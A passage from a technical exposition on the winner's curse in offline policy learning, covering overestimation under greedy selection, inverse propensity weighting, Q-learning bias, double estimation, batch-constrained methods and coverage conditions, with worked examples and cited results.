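$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i\varepsilon_i]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_i\varepsilon_i}\big]\le\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big]=n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and setting $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i\varepsilon_i]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For 1,000 options this limit is only $3.7\sigma$. Doubling the noise doubles the excess, while doubling the number of options adds much less, so logs with little data on some actions cause problems mainly by making $\sigma$ large.

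Differences between the true values reduce the excess. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. If $\Delta=\sigma$, the learner picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by $0.54\sigma$ on average. If $\Delta=3\sigma$, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate is $0.07\sigma$. These numbers come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed an error in their simulation. The original article gave $0.22\sigma$ instead of $0.54\sigma$, so the bias shrinks more slowly as $\Delta$ grows than they first reported.

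Correlated errors can also reduce the excess. Suppose two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the learner has a 75% chance of choosing an option whose estimate is too high, because it does so whenever at least one is. If the errors are always identical, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears.

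Two policies that agree in nine situations out of ten use mostly the same records, so their errors in those nine situations cancel when the learner compares them. The comparison then depends entirely on the tenth situation, where one policy chooses A and the other chooses B, and the shared records do not reduce the noise there.

### From oil leases to logged data

People first noticed the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease without knowing how much oil it holds, the most optimistic company tends to win and pay too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) summarizes a review of the evidence. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, the average winning bid was \$10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit,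 but groups of six or seven lost money, which is consistent with the overestimate growing as the number of options increases.

The same thing can happen without rival bidders, when one decision-maker picks the project with the best forecast. In 1984 Harrison and March, writing about management, called the resulting disappointment "postdecision surprise". The term "optimizer's curse" seems to come from Smith and Winkler's 2006 article, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

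*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) gives an early example of a log with a million records of action $a$ and a hundred of action $b$, and a learner that fits a single model to predict the rewards of both. Because $b$ makes up only about one record in ten thousand, the fitting gives up accuracy on $b$ to gain accuracy on $a$. Greedy selection then compares the two predictions as if they were equally accurate, and may choose $b$.

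This source of error differs from the one in the running example. A hundred records are enough to estimate the average reward of $b$ to within about 0.05, but a model that is too simple may still predict it badly. As part of their remedy, Strehl and colleagues gave rare records more weight when fitting the model, so that it would estimate every action's reward well.

### Overestimation and wrong choices

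A learner can overestimate the value of the action it chooses and still choose well. Suppose A and B both have a true value of 0.50 and 500 records each. The higher of their two estimates will be about 0.513 on average, but the learner loses nothing by choosing that action because both are equally good.

Berman and colleagues separate the two problems by measuring the winner's curse in two ways. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value, or the error on the chosen policy. The selective curse minus the global curse is the suboptimality. In the running example, the winner's estimate averages 0.635, so the global curse is 0.085. The selective curse is 0.122, so the expected loss is 0.037.

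With only two options, it makes little difference which one has the noisy estimate. If the errors are normal and independent with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and A is better by $\Delta$, the learner picks B with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Only the combined noise appears in the formula. A thin log therefore causes mistakes in both directions. If the true values in the running example were swapped, so that B was worth 0.55 and A 0.40, greedy selection on plain averages would wrongly stay with A in about 42% of logs. In about a third of those cases, the log would contain no B at all.

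Choosing the highest estimate favours rarely tried actions when there are several of them. If 21 equally good options have equally noisy estimates, each is chosen one time in 21. Suppose instead that the log determines one option's value almost exactly, while each of the other 20 estimates is as likely to be too high as too low. The well-measured option is then chosen only if all 20 are too low, which happens about one time in a million.

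In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box is reliably labelled as containing 50 coins. The other nine contain 45 each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, five of the nine were above 50 and the highest was 60, so choosing the highest label would have meant taking a box with 45 coins instead of the one with 50.

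Rarely tried actions are also often worse than the usual one. Berman and colleagues describe "champion-challenger" experiments, in which a company tests new versions against a default it has already optimized, so most challengers are unlikely to be improvements. Many nearly deterministic logs come from similar systems. The learner then has one precise estimate of a good action and many noisy estimates of mostly worse ones.

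### How often greedy selection picks B

B's chance of winning depends on the number of B records, which varies from log to log. The table covers the cases for plain averages, assuming that the learner gives B an estimate of 0 if the log contains no B records.

| Records of B | Share of logs | Chance that B's average is higher than A's | Share of logs in which B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
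| 1 | 27.1% | 40% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 16% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 35% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | about 28% | 1.5% |

The last column adds up to about 25%. The most common way to go wrong is with a single record, because one success gives B a perfect average. With two records, both must be successes, since one success and one failure average only 0.5, below A's average. With three records, two successes are enough. In the logs where B wins, its average is about 0.90, more than twice its true value.

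With inverse propensity weighting, the error rate is about 19%. Each success adds 0.5 to B's estimate, so B needs at least two successes to beat A. The rate is lower only because one success falls just short of A's 0.55. If A's true value were 0.45, one success would be enough and the error rate would rise to about 55%.

Adding more rare actions makes an error much more likely. Suppose there are 20 actions like B, each with propensity 0.002 and true value 0.40, which leaves A with propensity 0.96. Using plain averages, the learner chooses correctly only if all 20 averages are below A's, which has a probability of about $0.754^{20}$, or 0.4%. The error probability therefore exceeds 99%. It is already 43% with two such actions, 76% with five and 94% with ten. The logging policy in the 20-action case has a value of 0.544, and greedy selection almost always replaces it with a policy whose value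 is 0.40, because of estimates based on about 40 of the 1,000 records.

With only two actions, balancing the log nearly eliminates the problem. If A and B have 500 records each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is about 0.03, while the true difference is 0.15, so the learner picks B in only about one in a million logs. With more actions, each has fewer records, and errors can remain common even in a balanced log. If the 1,000 records are split equally among all 21 actions, each has about 48, and the error probability is still about 40%.

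A learner that chooses separately in each situation takes the same risk each time. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common situations, each identical to the running example and each with its own 1,000 records. The learner will pick B in about 246 of them, and seldom in fewer than 220 or more than 275. Its policy will have an estimated value of about 0.635 but a true value of about 0.513, which is lower than the logging policy's 0.5497. The learner's chance of doing worse than the logging policy rises from 25% in a single situation to near certainty over 1,000, even though the log now has a million records.

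### Recoding the rewards

The error rate of inverse propensity weighting also depends on how the analyst scores success and failure. Scoring a success as 0 and a failure as −1, instead of 1 and 0, subtracts 1 from every reward, so A is still better than B by 0.15. But the error rate rises from about 19% to about 30%.

A's estimate is now about −0.45. Each failure of B subtracts 0.5 from B's estimate and each success adds nothing, so B has the higher estimate exactly when the log contains no failure of B. This happens in 30% of logs. In 13.5% of logs, B has the higher estimate despite having no records, because the estimator gives an action with no records a value of 0, which is now the best possible score.

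Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the estimate by

$$\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i,$$

which is $c$ times the average weight. The average weight is 1 in expectation but not in any particular log. For the policy "always choose B", it is half the number of B records, so it is 0 with no records, 1 with two and 2 with four. Subtracting 1 from all the rewards therefore lowers B's estimate by the right amount only if the log happens to contain exactly two records of B. If it contains fewer, B's estimate falls too little and B looks better than before.

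With scores of 0 and 1, the estimator in effect treats missing records as failures, and with scores of −1 and 0 it treats them as successes. Scores of −0.5 and 0.5 are in between and give an error rate of about 25%. They lead to the same choices as doubly robust estimation with a predicted reward of 0.5 for both actions.

*Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (2020) shows that self-normalization removes this dependence, because dividing by the sum of the weights makes the change exactly $c$. However, *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a setting in which a policy can shrink that sum, and so raise the self-normalized estimate, just by moving away from the data, to the edge of the range of logged actions or beyond it. This problem is closely related to what Swaminathan and Joachims called propensity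 overfitting.

### When the log consists mostly of the best action

Greedy selection can fail even when the logging policy nearly always takes the best action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021) gives an example. The best action always yields a reward of exactly 0.5, so its estimate has no error. The other actions each yield 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and they rarely appear in the log. If one of them appears once and yields 1, its average is 1, and the greedy learner chooses it over the best action. If ten of them appear once each, the chance that at least one yields 1 is 94%, and the learner's expected reward is then 0.25 lower than the best action's.

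Their Proposition 1 generalises this. For any log length of at least 500 records and any $\varepsilon$ below 0.3, there is a problem in which the logging policy takes the best action at least 91% of the time, yet greedy selection has an expected suboptimality of at least $\varepsilon$.

The proof sets the number of actions to the cube of the number of records, so 500 records means 125 million actions. With so many actions, the log is very unlikely to contain any rare one more than once, but very likely to contain at least 20 records of rare actions in total. Each rare action is worse than the best action on average but has an even chance of giving a higher reward on any one try. Greedy selection avoids all the rare actions only if none of these 20 or more recorded tries gave a higher reward, and the probability of that is at most one in a million.

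The result describes a worst case in which the number of actions grows much faster than the log. If the actions and their propensities stay fixed, a longer log solves the problem. In the running example, the error rate of plain averages falls from 25% to about 9% with 10,000 records and to about 0.001% with 100,000. The proposition therefore shows only that knowing the best action is well covered is not enough to guarantee that greedy selection chooses well, however long the log is.

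### Why held-out data don't fix the choice

A common response to the winner's curse is to split the log, choose a policy using one part and estimate its value using the other. The held-out records did not influence the choice, so an estimator that is unbiased for any fixed policy is also unbiased for the chosen one. Strehl and colleagues relied on such a split and described evaluating policies on the data used to train them as an important open problem.

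Splitting the log corrects the reported value but doesn't change the choice. If the learner picked B, the policy is still worth 0.40, and the held-out data can at most show this. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) note that more sophisticated corrections also fix the evaluation but can't produce a better policy. Splitting also leaves fewer records for choosing an action. In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that a form of sample splitting gave the least biased estimates of the winner's value when the treatments were similar. To minimize suboptimality, however, they recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages, which use all the data.

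Adopting B only if it also wins on held-out data is an unreliable safeguard, because those data come from the same log and contain just as few records of B. If each half of the log has 500 records, the held-out half contains about one record of B on average, and in 37% of cases it contains none. Each rewarded record of B now adds 1 to its inverse propensity estimate, so the estimate is 0 in about 67% of held-out halves, 1 in 27% and at least 2 in 6%. In the third of cases where it is 1 or more, the held-out half would wrongly confirm that B is better than A. The estimate averages 0.40, the true value, but in any single log it is off by at least 0.40.

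Requiring B to win in both halves reduces the error rate of inverse propensity weighting from 19% to about 11%, but it also blocks good changes. When the true values are swapped so that B is better, greedy selection on the full log adopts B 67% of the time, while the learner that requires B to win in both halves adopts it only 18% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues explain that the effective sample size shrinks as a learned policy moves away from the logging policy. The test is therefore very noisy for a policy that owes its high estimate to a few lucky records, which is the kind of policy that most needs testing. This is one motive for inference-aware optimization, which takes the later test into account when choosing the policy.

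Some analysts avoid the noise by evaluating policies with a reward model instead of weights. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, examines this practice. Of 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from learned policies, 53 evaluated them this way. Fitting one model for choosing and another for evaluating, on separate halves of the data, removes the noise that the two would otherwise share, but it doesn't remove shared bias. For example, methods that prevent overfitting pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce. This happens in both halves, so a policy that exploits the bias in one model will look good in the other as well.

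To measure the effect, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could achieve higher employment than random assignment. The model-based method still estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% that published studies had reported for real refugee data. The real gains were not necessarily zero. After seeing this critique, the developers of one of the matching algorithms produced new estimates that did not depend on a reward model, and these established gains.

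## What changes when decisions follow one another?

With a single decision, an overestimate does harm only if the learner picks the overestimated action. When decisions follow one another, an overestimate can also distort earlier choices, because an action's value includes the value of the state it leads to. A few rewards that were high by chance in one state can mislead the learner in an earlier state, even one where it has plenty of data.

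### How an estimate becomes a training target

The *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the best policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns this equation into a learning procedure. For each logged step $(s,a,r,s')$, the learner computes a target,

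$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. It goes through the log repeatedly until the estimates settle. Training estimates on other estimates in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

The reward and the next state come from the log, but the last term of the target comes from the learner's estimates. The winner's curse therefore makes the target too high on average. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the error passes to the states before $s$, whose targets contain the inflated estimate of $Q(s,a)$.

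### A two-step example

Suppose each episode starts in a state with two actions, "stop" and "continue". Stopping ends the episode and succeeds with probability 0.80. Continuing gives no immediate reward and leads to a second state, which is the 21-action case from the previous section. There, action A has propensity 0.96 and value 0.55, and the 20 other actions each have propensity 0.002 and value 0.40. The best policy is to stop, because stopping is worth 0.80 and continuing is worth at most 0.55.

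The log has 2,000 episodes, and the logging policy chose between stopping and continuing with equal probability, so each has about 1,000 records. The estimate for stopping is accurate to about 0.013. In the second state, each of the 20 rare actions has about two records. On average, about three of these actions succeeded in all their records. At least one did in about 97% of logs, and in those logs the highest estimate in the second state is exactly 1.

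That 1 becomes the target for "continue". All 1,000 records of continuing have the same target, so averaging over them does not reduce the error. The learner compares 1 with 0.80, continues, and then takes a rare action worth 0.40, which is less than the logging policy's value of 0.672.

The wrong choice in the second state accounts for 0.15 of the loss, as it would in a one-step problem. The other 0.25 comes from the first state, where the learner had 1,000 records of each action. The log contained good evidence against continuing, since the episodes that continued earned only about 0.544 on average. Q-learning doesn't use that average, because it estimates what the best second action would earn, not what the logged actions earned.

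A learner can avoid the problem here by replacing the maximum with the value of the next logged action. This method, known as SARSA, estimates the value of the logging policy. It would give continuing a value of about 0.544, and a learner that maximized over these estimates would correctly stop. However, SARSA undervalues any state in which the logging policy usually acts badly.

### How the error grows over many steps

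In 1993 Thrun and Schwartz calculated the inflation of a single target. If the estimates for $m$ actions have random errors spread uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the target is too high by up to

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

The maximum can be too high even when the errors aren't random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors add up to zero but have a mean square of $C>0$, the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With two actions, one estimate is too high by $\sqrt C$ and the other is too low by the same amount, so the maximum is too high by $\sqrt C$.

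These formulas cover one step. If the maximum adds an error of $b$ at every state, the total error $B$ satisfies $B=\gamma(b+B)$, so

$$B=\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the total error is 99 times the error at a single step. For ten equally good actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the total is about 8.1, although no individual error exceeds 0.1.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice overestimation errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better. If every value were too high by the same amount, the learner would still choose the right actions. With a nearly deterministic log, the errors are largest where the learner considers many rare actions, which makes paths through poorly logged states look better than paths through well-logged ones.

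Experiments also show errors building up with the horizon. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares ordinary one-step Q-learning with an $n$-step version, which adds up $n$ logged rewards before it bootstraps. The one-step version had large value errors on long tasks and performed poorly whatever the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The $n$-step version uses fewer bootstrapped estimates between an action and its eventual result, but the rewards it adds up reflect the logging policy's choices, good or bad. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) tests both versions on a task whose true values are known. The one-step version accumulated error as the horizon grew, and the $n$-step version failed when the data contained bad actions.

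### Double estimation

Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy in 2010, called *Double Q-learning*. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it, so an action chosen for a lucky estimate keeps that estimate. Double Q-learning trains two sets of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and assigns each record at random to one of them. When it updates $Q_1$, the target is

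$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big),$$

so $Q_1$ chooses the action and $Q_2$ values it. Updates to $Q_2$ reverse the roles.

For a single maximum, the second set works like held-out data and removes the upward bias. The result is then correct or too low on average, because the chosen action may not be the best one. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) describes the double estimator as biased downward.

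In the two-step example, suppose the learner uses one half of the log to choose the second action and the other half to estimate its value. Each rare action has about one record per half. The learner still chooses a rare action in about 98% of logs, but the high estimate from the first half doesn't automatically carry over to the second. In 37% of cases, the second half has no record of the chosen action, and the learner uses a default value of 0. Otherwise the estimate averages 0.40. The estimate exceeds the 0.80 for stopping in about 18% of logs, compared with 97% for ordinary Q-learning.

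So double estimation usually corrects the first decision but not the second. A learner that reached the second state would still nearly always choose a rare action over A. It also couldn't recognize a rare action worth 0.95, because a single success would look the same as the three or four lucky successes among the other actions. The method changes how the learner uses the log, which still has only about 40 records for 20 actions.

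Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the idea by training DQN (deep Q-network) to play Atari video games for 200 million frames per game. DQN is a version of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network. In the six games they plotted, it consistently overestimated the value of its own policy, and in two extreme cases its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate and its scores were higher. However, both learners could keep collecting data as they played, which a learner limited to logged data can't do.

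### Values for actions that are not in the log

So far, the errors have come from too few records. In the two-step example, a log ten times as long would contain about 20 records of each rare action, and the learner would wrongly continue in only about 1% of logs. But a neural network also assigns values to actions with no records. Those values depend on how the network generalizes from other records, and they can be badly wrong even if the data have no noise.

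An experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues shows this without any reinforcement learning. In each state, they gave all ten actions the same true value. They then fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a few sampled states. Each action's samples had gaps in different places, so the ten curves had different values in between the sampled states. The highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but had larger errors in the gaps.

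*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named this problem in offline learning *extrapolation error*, in which the learner assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs it has not seen. The paper lists three related causes. The log may contain nothing similar to the pair, or too few transitions to show where an action usually leads. Training may also fit common pairs closely at the expense of the pairs the new policy would choose.

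Their smallest example has two states, two actions and no randomness. Action $a_1$ earns 1 in state $s_0$, and everything else earns 0. The log contains only the best behaviour, which is to take $a_1$ in $s_0$, move to $s_1$, and take $a_0$ to return. The learner estimates an action's value from records of the same action in other states, weighted by similarity. Its only record of $a_1$ comes from $s_0$, so it gives $a_1$ the same high value in $s_1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, it values $a_1$ at 5.26 and $a_0$ at 4.74 in both states. It therefore always takes $a_1$, which earns nothing in $s_1$. More records of the same two steps would not change this.

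The problem can be worse when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint or the dose of a drug. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that common networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, tend to behave linearly outside the range of the data. Suppose the log contains doses from 0 to 1, and the estimated value rises by 0.2 between 0.9 and 1. If the network continues this line, its estimate for a dose of 2 will be 2.0 higher than for a dose of 1. A nearly deterministic log makes such errors likely because it covers only a narrow range of actions in each state.

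Bootstrapping then spreads these values as it spreads noise. An invented value becomes part of a target, and the learner can repeatedly revise it upward without comparing it with a real reward. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, notes that bias in the targets can grow exponentially with the horizon. More data doesn't reduce the part of the bias that comes from the limits of the chosen function.

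### The batch-constrained experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested an actor-critic method called DDPG, in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimated values. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an offline learner on three kinds of data, which they called batches:

- **Final buffer:** everything an online learner recorded over a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions for exploration.
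- **Concurrent:** the data of an online learner as it trained, with less noise. The online and offline learners used identical records.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from an already trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the concurrent case, the gap was large in every trial, although both learners used the same algorithm and data. The imitation case is the closest to a nearly deterministic log. The learner soon switched from the expert's actions to others that it overvalued, and it failed to learn the task. But learning was also unstable with the final buffer, which was large and varied, so narrow data can't be the only cause.

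Their remedy was Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). A separate model learns to generate actions like those in the log. BCQ samples several of them, adjusts each within a small range, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This amounts to *behaviour cloning* (copying the logged actions without using rewards) when there is one sample and no adjustment, and to ordinary greedy selection when samples and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ matched or beat the logging policy on every task, though behaviour cloning did best on the expert data.

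A fourth test used 100,000 steps from an expert, with 30% of the actions chosen at random and heavy noise added to the rest. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning both did poorly, but BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simple version of BCQ, which considers only logged state-action pairs, does at least as well as the logging policy. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, so one record is enough to learn a pair's reward and next state. That assumption fails in the two-step example, where the simple version may choose a rare action because of one lucky success in the log. Ignoring unlogged pairs prevents errors from made-up values, but the estimates for rarely logged pairs can still be noisy.

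### The Atari benchmark

A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019), used nine Atari games with a single logging policy for each. The logging policy was a DQN player that had trained for 10 million steps. It then recorded 10 million new steps, choosing actions at random 20% of the time in four-fifths of episodes and 0.1% of the time in the rest. If episodes were equally long, about 16% of its actions were random. This is more exploration than in many commercial systems, though one action still dominated in each state.

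The researchers adapted BCQ to a fixed list of actions by letting the learner consider only actions whose estimated propensity is more than 30% of the most common action's. They compared it with DQN, two DQN variants (QR-DQN and REM) and other methods, and averaged the results over three runs.

DQN and its variants did poorly. Even QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally scored below the logging policy with its random actions included. BCQ beat every other method in every game, but in most games it only matched the logging policy with those random actions removed. The researchers described this as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

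The threshold explains both results. In the two-step example, each rare action's propensity is about 0.2% of A's, so BCQ would exclude all 20 rare actions. It would then value continuing at 0.55 and correctly stop. It would still stop even if one of the rare actions were worth 0.95.

Earlier in 2019, Agarwal and colleagues had found that standard algorithms could learn Atari games offline about as well as online. Their log contained a DQN player's entire training history, 50 million steps from a policy that kept changing. That log was larger and more varied than the benchmark's, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

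### Narrow data in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds narrow logs difficult to learn from. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets* (Wang, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) reports that every algorithm tested could lose a lot of performance when the logging policy became less random or when several policies contributed data. The usual summaries of a dataset, such as the spread of its returns or the number of distinct state-action pairs, did not reliably identify the difficult cases.

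The clearest evidence on greedy selection comes from varying how closely the learner must stay to the logged actions. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) did this with TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that trades off estimated value against distance from the logged actions. They used nine simulated robot tasks from D4RL, a benchmark on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. In the table, a larger $T$ puts more weight on estimated value.

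| Weight on estimated value | TD3+BC, mean score | TD3+BC, share of results below 20 | Four-actor chain, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 0% | 69.1 |
| $T$ from 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 27.8% | 79.9 |
| $T$ from 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 66.7% | 41.4 |

TD3+BC gets much worse as it relies more on its value estimates. The last column is for a chain of four policies. The first stays close to the logged actions, and each later policy stays close to the one before it. Only the first policy supplies actions for the training targets, so the final policy can move far from the data without feeding overestimated values back into training. This may be why moderate values of $T$ work so well. Choi and colleagues found that the first policy stayed closer to the data than TD3+BC's policy did, while the last moved further away, but they did not show that the value estimates were more accurate.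 The chain also did poorly at the highest values of $T$.

Comparisons between algorithms are less conclusive. On *NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark of small logs from cautious policies, only one of the offline methods tested beat both behaviour cloning and the logging policy without its noise. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets and found no algorithm that was best overall. Careful tuning often changed the rankings, and made behaviour cloning much more competitive than earlier comparisons suggested. An untuned baseline can therefore make a new method look better than it is.

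Evidence also suggests that value estimates are often not the main obstacle. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of data for learning values separately from the amount for learning the policy. How the learner turned values into a policy often mattered more than how it learned the values, and many failures occurred in states unlike any in the log. But the methods studied already avoid estimating values for unlogged actions during value learning, so the results suggest what limits performance once extrapolation error is under control, and don't show that the error is harmless. Park and colleagues also recommend collecting data with wide coverage, even from mediocre policies.

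*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for scheduling problems, where the variety of logged actions mattered more than the quality of the logged schedules. Scheduling is a favourable case because rewards arrive throughout the task and match the final objective exactly.

### Several rare actions in a row

A learner can avoid bootstrapping altogether by weighting whole trajectories. The inverse propensity estimator then multiplies the weights of all the steps:

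$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}{\pi_0(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t^{(i)}.$$

The products can become very large. Suppose a policy differs from the usual choice at three steps, and the logging policy takes each of the necessary actions with probability 0.01. All three occur with probability $0.01^3$, or once in a million trajectories. A matching trajectory has a weight of at least a million, and a log of a million trajectories has a 37% chance of containing none. Collecting 100 matches would take about 100 million trajectories, compared with 10,000 if the policy differed at only one step.

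Small differences between the policies also multiply across steps. Jiang and Xie show that if no single-step weight exceeds $C$, the error over $H$ steps is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^H/n}$. With $C=1.1$ and 100 steps, $C^H$ is about 13,800. $C^H$ stays moderate only if $C$ is close to $1+1/H$, so the new policy has to be almost the same as the old one.

Jiang and Xie call this the *curse of horizon* and give an example where the problem is artificial. The example has only one state, and the logging policy chooses between two actions at random. Over 20 steps, any particular sequence of actions occurs about once in a million trajectories. But 1,000 trajectories contain about 10,000 records of each action, enough to evaluate any policy accurately. Value-based methods can use these records because they combine all visits to a state, however the system got there.

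Combining records works only if the relevant states appear in the log often enough. If the three states in the earlier example occur in every trajectory, 10,000 trajectories provide about 100 records of each rare action. But if each later state can be reached only by taking the rare action in the state before it, the third rare action appears only once in a million trajectories, and no estimator can make up for the missing records.

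Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result using a "combination lock", in which only the right sequence of actions leads to the reward. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

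This holds for any learning algorithm, even if the logging policy explores uniformly, which is the best choice when nothing is known about the problem. For other logging policies, the product of the inverse propensities of the necessary actions replaces the power of $A$. If three of those actions each have propensity 0.01, together they contribute a factor of a million.

This worst case remains even when the logging policy is already good. Xiao and colleagues show that even halving its suboptimality can require exponentially many episodes. The exponential growth disappears if the horizon or the number of states is small and fixed, or if the learner can sample any state-action pair directly, as in a simulator.

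## How much of the space of actions must the log cover?

A log can be useful without many records of every action. In the running example, a learner that could rule out B in advance would choose A correctly however few records of B it had. How much the log must contain depends on which policies the learner might choose and how it chooses among them. Researchers state this requirement as a *coverage* condition, which statisticians call *overlap*. These conditions range from covering every action to covering only the actions that a single good policy would take.

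### A minimum propensity for every action

The strictest common condition sets a floor $\kappa$ under every propensity:

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\ge\kappa\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }a.$$

In the running example the floor is 0.002. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, assume such a floor and prove a guarantee for greedy selection with inverse propensity weighting, which they call empirical welfare maximization. Their setting has two treatments, known propensities and a fixed class of rules for assigning the treatments. If outcomes lie in a range of width $M$, the expected suboptimality of the greedy rule is at most

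$$C_1\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac vn},$$

where $C_1$ is a constant and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of situations that the rules can divide between the two treatments in every possible way. If each rule treats the people whose weighted sum of $d$ characteristics passes some threshold, $v$ is $d+1$. In the running example, which has a single situation, $v$ is 1. The proof is a version of the $2R$ argument: it bounds the largest error among all the candidate rules and doubles it.

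The factor $1/\kappa$ is larger than it needs to be. Jin and colleagues state the guarantee in a sharper form, with a loss proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{\kappa n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A square root is possible because weights are rarely as large as $1/\kappa$. They average 1, so their mean square is at most $1/\kappa$ and not $1/\kappa^2$. Jiang and Xie use this fact to get the same square root for the estimated value of any one policy.

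The two formulas give very different sample sizes when propensities are small. Suppose all the constants are 1 and the analyst wants to guarantee a loss below 0.15, the gap between A and B. The first formula requires about 11 million records and the second about 22,000, of which about 44 would be records of B.

Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that no method can guarantee an expected loss below about $0.03M\sqrt{v/n}$. The worst-case loss of greedy selection therefore shrinks at the fastest possible rate as the log grows. However, $\kappa$ doesn't appear in this lower bound, so the result doesn't show that greedy selection makes the best use of a log with tiny propensities.

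The loss can shrink faster if the treatments work almost equally well for only a few people. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that the rate then improves from $\sqrt{v/n}$ towards $v/n$, provided that the class contains the best possible rule. The running example is an easy case because A is better by 0.15, so the error rate falls quickly once the log has a few dozen records of B.

When analysts have to estimate the propensities, a propensity floor also ensures that small estimation errors do little damage. Jin and colleagues show that a learner doesn't need the floor if the propensities are known exactly, but they leave open the case of estimated propensities, which includes most medical records.

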